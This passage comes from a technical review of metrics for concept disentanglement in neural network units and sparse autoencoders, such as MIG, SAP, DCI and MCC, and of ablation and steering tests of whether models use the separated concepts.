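where p_jk is R_jk divided by the total of row j, and q_jk is R_jk divided by the total of column k. Both scores are 1 if all the importance is in one cell and 0 if it is spread evenly. The layer's compactness is the average of C_k over concepts. Its modularity is a weighted average of D_j over units, in which each unit's weight is its share of all the importance in the table. Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the concepts.

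The next table applies all three methods to the same invented scores. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit.

| | "French" | "Question" | Share of total | D_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 44% | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 44% | 0.19 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 11% | 1 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| C_k | 0.54 | 0.49 | | |

MIG and SAP both average the gaps and give 0.50. DCI gives a modularity of 0.64 and a compactness of 0.52. Its informativeness, which depends on how well the units together predict each concept, can't be calculated from the table.

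Suppose the layer also contains exact copies of units 1 and 2. The concepts are as easy to recover as before, but the two highest values in each column are now equal, so MIG and SAP fall to 0. DCI's modularity barely changes, at 0.62, and its compactness falls to 0.32. In simulations by Carbonneau and colleagues, MIG and SAP were also 0 whether each concept had two identical units or four, while DCI with decision trees gave a compactness of 0.7 for two and 0.4 for four. With a lasso, DCI gave a perfect compactness of 1.0 in both cases, because the lasso keeps one copy and drops the others.

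A MIG of 0 can therefore mean that no unit carries the concept or that two units carry it perfectly. Intermediate values are ambiguous too. Julka and colleagues simulated codes (sets of units) with every combination of high and low modularity, compactness and explicitness. A modular, compact code that had lost much of the information about the concepts had a MIG of 0.45, and a modular code that kept all the information but spread each concept over two units had a MIG of 0.49. Their DCI scores were clearly different. The first code scored 0.99 for compactness and 0.44 for informativeness, and the second scored 0.68 and 1.00.

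These scores are still in use. *GDLAM* (2026) reports MIG, DCI and a separate modularity score for a model of robot actions, with seven components of the robot's movement as the concepts. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports MIG and only the modularity part of DCI. To compare papers, readers need to check which part of DCI each one reports and which predictor it uses.

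### Noise and mixing

Carbonneau and colleagues also tested the scores on simulated layers whose quality they could control. They started with eight concepts and eight units, with each unit an exact copy of one concept, and gradually replaced the activations with random noise. In this test, explicitness should fall steadily, while modularity and compactness should stay high as long as any signal remains, because no unit encodes a second concept.

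Scores based on binned mutual information fell quickly, because noise moves activations into neighbouring bins. This makes a low MIG hard to interpret. Even if test unit A were the only informative unit in its layer, MIG for its concept would be just 0.36 in a balanced sample.

DCI with a lasso had the opposite problem: it scored pure noise above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. The lasso sets most of its weights to zero and leaves a few nonzero by chance. DCI then divides these by their total, so a few tiny weights look like units that each specialise in one concept. The predictor's accuracy, which DCI calls informativeness, would reveal the problem, so papers should always report it with modularity and compactness.

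In another test, the researchers blended each unit's concept with a neighbouring one until every unit depended equally on two concepts. Most scores based on information or predictors fell steadily, but some reached 0 at the equal blend, so a unit that carries two concepts gets the same score as one that carries all eight. DCI gives these units different scores, with a modularity of 0.67 for a unit whose importance is split equally between two of eight concepts. An older type of score, which is based on the units that change least when one concept is held fixed, stayed high throughout, and one version gave even the equal blend a perfect score.

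All of these scores assume that concepts line up with individual units. Rotating a perfect layer, so that each concept becomes a direction across several units, would lower its modularity and compactness even though the concepts would remain just as separate. Carbonneau and colleagues regard this as a flaw. The lower scores are correct for someone who wants to know whether single units are interpretable, but they don't mean that the network has confused the concepts.

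### How often the metrics agree

To see whether the choice of metric matters for trained networks, Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two image datasets. A β-VAE is an autoencoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and is penalised for using too much information. The 36 models covered every combination of six penalty strengths and six list lengths. Different metrics often ranked the models differently, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Two people could therefore choose different models even if their metrics were designed to measure the same property.

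Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets, using six training methods with six settings each and 50 random seeds. Most metrics agreed well on simple images of white shapes and on some variants of that dataset, but only mildly on the other datasets. In one pair of models that looked about equally disentangled, the first had twice the MIG of the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI modularity (0.77 versus 0.94).

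The researchers also measured how well one metric works for choosing a model that does well on another. They picked the settings that scored best on the first metric, then used the second to compare a model trained with those settings and a different random seed against a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the chosen settings did at least as well. If the first metric were uninformative about the second, this share would be about half.

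| Final comparison uses | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the aggregation. When Locatello and colleagues applied each aggregation to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI's compactness ranked models similarly, while DCI's modularity gave a less similar ranking. MIG and SAP measure compactness, so they don't penalise a unit for carrying several concepts, although they are often treated as general measures of disentanglement. The rest of the disagreement comes from the table, since tables built with mutual information, decision trees and linear classifiers sometimes differed in which concepts they showed a model had mixed. Locatello and colleagues recommend DCI's aggregation, preferably applied to both tree importances and mutual information.

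Scores also depend on the random seed used in training. The training method and its settings together explained 59% of the variation in scores on average, and the seed accounted for the rest. If researchers train only one copy of each of two autoencoder designs, a difference in their scores could easily be due to luck.

Julka and colleagues also found that metrics disagreed across 45 models trained on images of coloured 3D objects. MIG correlated negatively with every other metric except the compactness part of their own metric, EDI. EDI subtracts the root mean square of all the other values from the highest value, rather than only the second-highest as MIG does, so it doesn't fall to 0 when a concept has two identical units among many.

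### When a better layer gets a lower score

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives an example in which an improvement lowers the score. The images show blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles in equal numbers. Unit 1 is always off for blue squares, always on for yellow circles, and on at random half the time for the other two kinds, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. Unit 2 is pure noise. In an improved network, unit 2 predicts shape with 70% accuracy and still carries no information about colour.

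| | Original network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| MIG for colour | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MIG for shape | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Average SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DCI modularity | 0 | 0.24 |
| DCI compactness | 1 | 0.52 |

The improved network is closer to having one unit per concept, because unit 1 now only has to lose its information about shape. But MIG and SAP treat unit 1 as the best unit for both concepts, so unit 2's new ability narrows the gap between the best and second-best units for shape and lowers both scores. The DCI figures use the formulas above, with mutual information as the importance. Mahon and colleagues point out that the average of the two DCI scores also falls. The separate scores correctly show that the units have become more specialised and that two of them now encode shape.

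Mahon and colleagues solve this by matching every concept to a different unit, choosing the matches with the highest total mutual information. They then measure how well each matched unit predicts its concept, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score rises from 0.25 to 0.45 in the example.

Their other objection is that a table of single-unit scores misses information that exists only in combinations of units. Suppose a concept is present whenever exactly one of two units is on, and each unit is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither unit alone gives any information about the concept, so the concept's column contains only zeros, yet the two units together determine it. To detect such cases, Mahon and colleagues remove the matched unit and train a small neural network on all the others. For β-VAEs trained on images of 3D shapes, a classifier with access to every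 unit was 99.8% accurate on average, and removing the matched unit lowered its accuracy by only 8 percentage points, so most of the information was also available elsewhere in the layer.

The matched-unit score also predicted how well a classifier recognised new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.85 across six training methods and three datasets, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.31 for SAP. But nearly all models performed close to chance on some datasets, so these correlations partly reflect differences between datasets. On the 3D shapes alone, the three scores' correlations were much closer (0.85 for the matched-unit score, 0.80 for MIG and 0.73 for SAP), though there were only six methods to compare.

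### Correlated concepts and wide layers

If two concepts usually occur together, a perfect unit for one also predicts the other. Suppose each concept is present in half of the inputs, their labels agree on 90% of inputs, and the layer has one perfect unit for each. Each unit provides 1 bit about its own concept and 0.53 bits about the other, so MIG is 0.47 instead of 1. If the labels agree on 99% of inputs, MIG is 0.08. SAP, which is based on accuracy, is 0.10 at 90% agreement and 0.01 at 99%. A test set with equal numbers of all four label combinations would restore MIG to 1 and SAP to 0.5. SAP can't exceed 0.5 here because even an uninformative unit predicts a balanced label correctly half the time. It is therefore worth searching for inputs that contain only one of the two concepts.

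DCI can avoid this problem if each predictor relies only on the perfect unit, but that doesn't always happen. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) made one concept an exact function of another and gave each its own perfect unit. DCI's modularity dipped because the predictor could use either unit equally well and divided the importance between them.

Correlation between concepts can also give a bad layer a high score. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each concept to a unit and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. In the same study, Joshi and colleagues built layers in which every unit was a blend of all the concepts. As the concepts became more correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97, because a blend of nearly identical concepts resembles each of them.

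Another problem is that a layer with many units can score well without separating concepts. This particularly affects sparse autoencoders, which have far more units than there are labelled concepts. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of units in a blended layer from 1.5 to 10 per concept, DCI's modularity rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although the units were still blends. MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83 when there were half as many units as inputs, because with so few inputs some units correlate with a concept by chance. The researchers consider MCC unreliable unless there are more than about ten inputs per unit, which would mean about 160,000 labelled inputs for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. They advise reporting the score of a random layer of the same size alongside the real layer's score.

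DCI's compactness depends on the layer's width too, because the logarithm's base is the number of units. A concept spread evenly over ten units scores 0.50 in a layer of 100 units and 0.76 in a layer of 16,000, although an auditor would have to watch ten units in either case.

### What an average over units hides

Some layer scores leave out the comparison between concepts and average a separability score over units, as Fereidouni and colleagues do with the JS distance. The next table compares four ways to summarise unit scores in invented layers of 1,000 units. The activity-weighted mean weights each unit by the share of inputs on which it is active. That share is 1% for the excellent units, 0.01% for the rarely active ones, zero for dead units (those that never activate) and 10% for all others.

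| Layer | Mean | Median | Maximum | Activity-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 excellent units score 0.9, 990 score 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| All units score 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 400 units score 0.25, 600 are dead and score 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 400 units score 0.1, 600 rarely active units score 1 by chance | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The mean puts the layer with ten excellent units last, and it can't distinguish a layer of weak units from one in which most units are dead and the rest are better. The median doesn't reflect anything that happens in fewer than half of the units, so it is of little use for sparse autoencoders. The maximum finds the excellent units, but it also picks up units that score high by chance, and it tends to rise as a layer gets wider. Weighting by activity removes the dead units and the chance high scores, but it also gives almost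 no weight to good detectors of rare concepts.

An auditor can get a more useful summary by finding the best unit for each concept on one set of inputs, scoring it on another, and averaging the scores over concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an image benchmark with a similar aim. The benchmark combines several objects in one picture and checks whether each kind of object has a latent that activates when it is present. Scoring only the best units ignores useless ones, so the share of dead units and the number of units above a chosen score need to be reported separately.

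Averages over units also depend on how complete the list of concepts is. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a perfect layer for eight concepts using labels for only some of them. MIG, SAP and DCI stayed at their maximum, because MIG and SAP average over concepts and DCI gives almost no weight to units that predict none of the labelled concepts. Two other modularity scores fell because they average over all units equally, including those that carry unlabelled concepts. In a language model, most units probably track unlabelled concepts, so an unweighted average would penalise a layer for representing more than the researcher tested.

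Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each concept separately. A layer score of 0.7 could mean that every concept is fairly well separated, or that seven out of ten are perfect and the other three are missing.

### Results for sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied MCC and an extended version of DCI to sparse autoencoders. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the training data. They used the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

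All the autoencoder designs scored high on modularity and informativeness, but the models' own neurons did not. The autoencoders also scored high on explicitness, the extended DCI's measure of how simple a predictor can be and still recover the concepts. Their compactness was relatively low. Although most latents responded to one concept, each concept was spread over several latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. MIG and SAP would be poor choices for such autoencoders, because the gaps they measure shrink whenever two latents carry a concept about equally well.

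The high modularity should be interpreted with some caution. These autoencoders have many more latents than the four labelled concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found that extra units can raise a blended layer's score. As with sparse probing, the natural comparison is an untrained autoencoder, which Mueller and colleagues included for MCC.

Probes trained on the labels scored clearly higher on MCC than the autoencoders until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.9. The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. One autoencoder design scored about the same at every level of correlation. It learns from the differences between the activations for pairs of sentences, instead of from single sentences. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences, so a researcher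 may not need to train a new one for each set of concepts.

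## Testing whether the model uses the separated concept

The scores described so far use only activations and labels, so they can't show whether later layers use a unit. Setting all the weights leading out of the unit to zero would remove its effect on the rest of the network, but its scores would stay the same.

A network can separate a concept as a by-product of computing something else. Suppose a unit counts accented letters, and later layers use the count only for spelling. The unit will separate French text from English well, but it won't affect which language the model chooses to write in.

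### Removing a unit or pushing it up

To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers change its activation and measure the effect on the output. Removing a unit, or ablation, usually means fixing its activation at zero. Steering means pushing the layer's activations along the unit's direction. For latent i of a sparse autoencoder, with activation f_i(x) and direction d_i, the two interventions turn the layer's activations x into

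$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

where α is the strength of the push. If ablation damages the model's handling of the concept, the model was relying on the unit. If steering works, the direction can change the output, but a large α may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

The effect on the target concept means little by itself. An ablation that lowers accuracy on nouns by 60 percentage points is poor evidence of a noun unit if it lowers accuracy on verbs by the same amount. Researchers also measure the effect on other concepts and on general performance, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text. Repeating the intervention with random units or directions shows how much damage any disturbance of that size would do.

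The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. If the activation is normally around 10, setting it to zero puts it far outside its usual range, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. In image networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, even though the average seems safer.

### Class-selective units in image networks

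In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units with the highest class selectivity index are also the most important. They used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where removing less selective units tended to do more damage. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, although the two seemed related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

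Overall performance can miss the effect of removing a unit that serves one class. A network that misclassified every image from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and gains on other classes could hide that loss. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing a class-selective unit lowers accuracy on specific classes, though not always on the class the unit prefers.

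Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because it removes a unit from a network that trained with it. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos got around this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by changing the training itself:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity index}$$

Here α is the weight on selectivity. A positive α rewards the network for having selective units, and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity.

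| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

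Increasing selectivity hurt all three networks. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly at the smallest setting tested and was about 25% at α = 5.

Training could move a network's selectivity from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty doesn't apply. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective weighted sum of units in each layer. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

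The experiment shows that these networks don't need units with a high selectivity index. They may still need units that separate classes, because a unit with a different activation range for each of ten classes can have a low index and still carry a lot of information. Both papers studied only image classifiers.

### Does a higher separability score allow cleaner erasure?

Fereidouni and colleagues tested their JS distance-based layer score by trying to erase one concept at a time from a language model. They measured selective erasure as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. One method, full masking, zeroes the units most active for the concept. Four partial methods only weaken activations. The researchers' own method, APP, estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that share,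 so an activation that is 90% likely to come from the target shrinks to a tenth of its size.

With the sparser of Gemma-2-2B's two 65k autoencoders, APP lowered accuracy by 54.1 points on the target type of named entity and by 3.3 points on the other types. On the model's ordinary neurons, the drops were only 9.2 and 1.2 points. Full masking was much less selective. On parts of speech, it lowered accuracy by 67.6 points for both the target and the others, although this autoencoder's separability score on that dataset is 0.600.

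Seven layers (two of neurons and five of latents) and five datasets give 35 pairs of scores for separability and selective erasure. The correlation between the two scores was 0.771 for the average of the partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that separability reliably predicts how selective an erasure will be, and that partial methods make better use of it.

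Pooling neurons and autoencoders weakens this inference. Autoencoders average 0.58 for separability and 35 points for selective erasure, while neurons average 0.35 and 11 points. Any other difference between neurons and autoencoder latents that helps erasure, such as sparsity, would therefore also produce a positive correlation between separability and erasure. The first row of the next table comes from the paper, and the other rows are new calculations from its published results.

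| Data | Pairs | Partial methods | Full masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Neurons only | 10 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoders only | 25 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoders only, relative to each dataset's average | 25 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The correlation holds within each group, so pooling doesn't explain all of it. But among autoencoders alone, separability predicts full masking better than it predicts partial suppression, which is the reverse of the paper's ranking.

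The last row removes differences between datasets, such as news topics being easier than emotions both to separate and to erase. It shows whether, on the same concepts, the autoencoder with the higher score allows cleaner erasure, which is what a researcher choosing between autoencoders would want to know. For partial methods, the correlation of 0.24 from 25 pairs is too weak to distinguish from zero.

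The experiment's design further limits what the result shows. APP uses the same conditional distributions as the separability score, so some agreement between them is expected. The researchers intervened just before the model's output layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the layers before that point use units from earlier in the network. APP also leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average, so it would never change test unit C's rare activations around 20, the only ones that matter for detecting the concept.

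### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* measured both detection and steering on the same 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

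| Method | Detection (ROC area) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by ROC area | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods are almost equally good at detection, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. The two autoencoder rows show the risk of picking units by separability most directly. Choosing the latent with the highest ROC area greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

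Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that autoencoders did poorly at steering because researchers were choosing the wrong latents. They gave each latent two scores. The input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of those promoted tokens. In Gemma-2, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and latents in late layers high output scores, but few scored high on both. One latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school".

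Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score on *AxBench* to 0.546 at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.470 at another. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the benchmark's published figures. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered runs (0.293 and 0.387), the gains are 86% and 21%. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents fail, which makes a higher average easier to reach. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes the benchmark's low ranking of autoencoders. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) agrees with the narrower point that picking latents by their statistical association with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

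Features that separate a concept well can fail to control the model's behavior. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, with a ROC area of 1.000. One autoencoder latent fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. But amplifying that latent up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse to answer more often, and removing the 500 neurons that best distinguished the groups at layer 15 changed nothing. Adding the difference between the groups' mean activations, which also separated them perfectly, made the model invent more answers.

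These failures show that the signal has little control over refusal, but the model could still use it for something else. In the same model, one direction both detected and controlled a different behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting. Pushing along that direction removed the formatting from every answer, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) likewise found that directions for detecting a concept can often steer it, but the detection and steering vectors can also be very different.

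In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) offers the partial explanation that a concept can be present in a form the model's output can't yet use. He applied each model's output layer directly to its intermediate activations and counted how often this gave the right next word. Across 24 matched pairs of answers in five models, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering would work (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). For sequences such as the days of the week, a nonlinear probe at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B could recover the next item 91% of the time, but the output layer could recover nothing until layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. However, this accuracy and steering success both rise with depth, and controlling for depth lowered their correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51.

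Even latents that pass a check on their output can be hard to steer with. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, chose latents that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that shifted the model's output when amplified. They then looked for the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Depending on the model and layer, between 0% and 46% of the latents did not produce that increase within the range tested. The study's controls don't include random directions, so any strong push might have produced some of the successes.

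### Important units with low scores

A low score can also mislead, because the model may use many low-scoring units together. Suppose a layer spreads a concept over hundreds of weak units like B, and a later layer adds them up, as a whole-layer probe can. No single unit would stand out in a ranking, and removing any one would have almost no effect, even though together they identify the concept almost perfectly.

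A unit may also look unimportant because others compensate when it is removed. If two units carry the same signal and later layers need only one of them, the concept is lost only when both are removed. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, can become robust to it by storing the same information in several places. Redundancy may also explain why tests of class selectivity disagree. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports that Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) confirmed the weak results for removing single units but, when they removed many units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

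Other units matter because of their effect on the output, regardless of which inputs activate them. Arad and colleagues describe a latent at layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair, but the tokens that activated it most were unrelated to the hair-related words it promotes. A search for a "hair" unit by separability could easily miss it. In the extreme case, a unit has the same large activation on every input. Its separability is zero for every concept, but later layers may rely on that constant value, and setting it to zero could break the model.

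To show that a model does not use a concept, an auditor has to remove groups of units, including low-scoring ones, and check whether a newly trained probe can still detect the concept in later layers.
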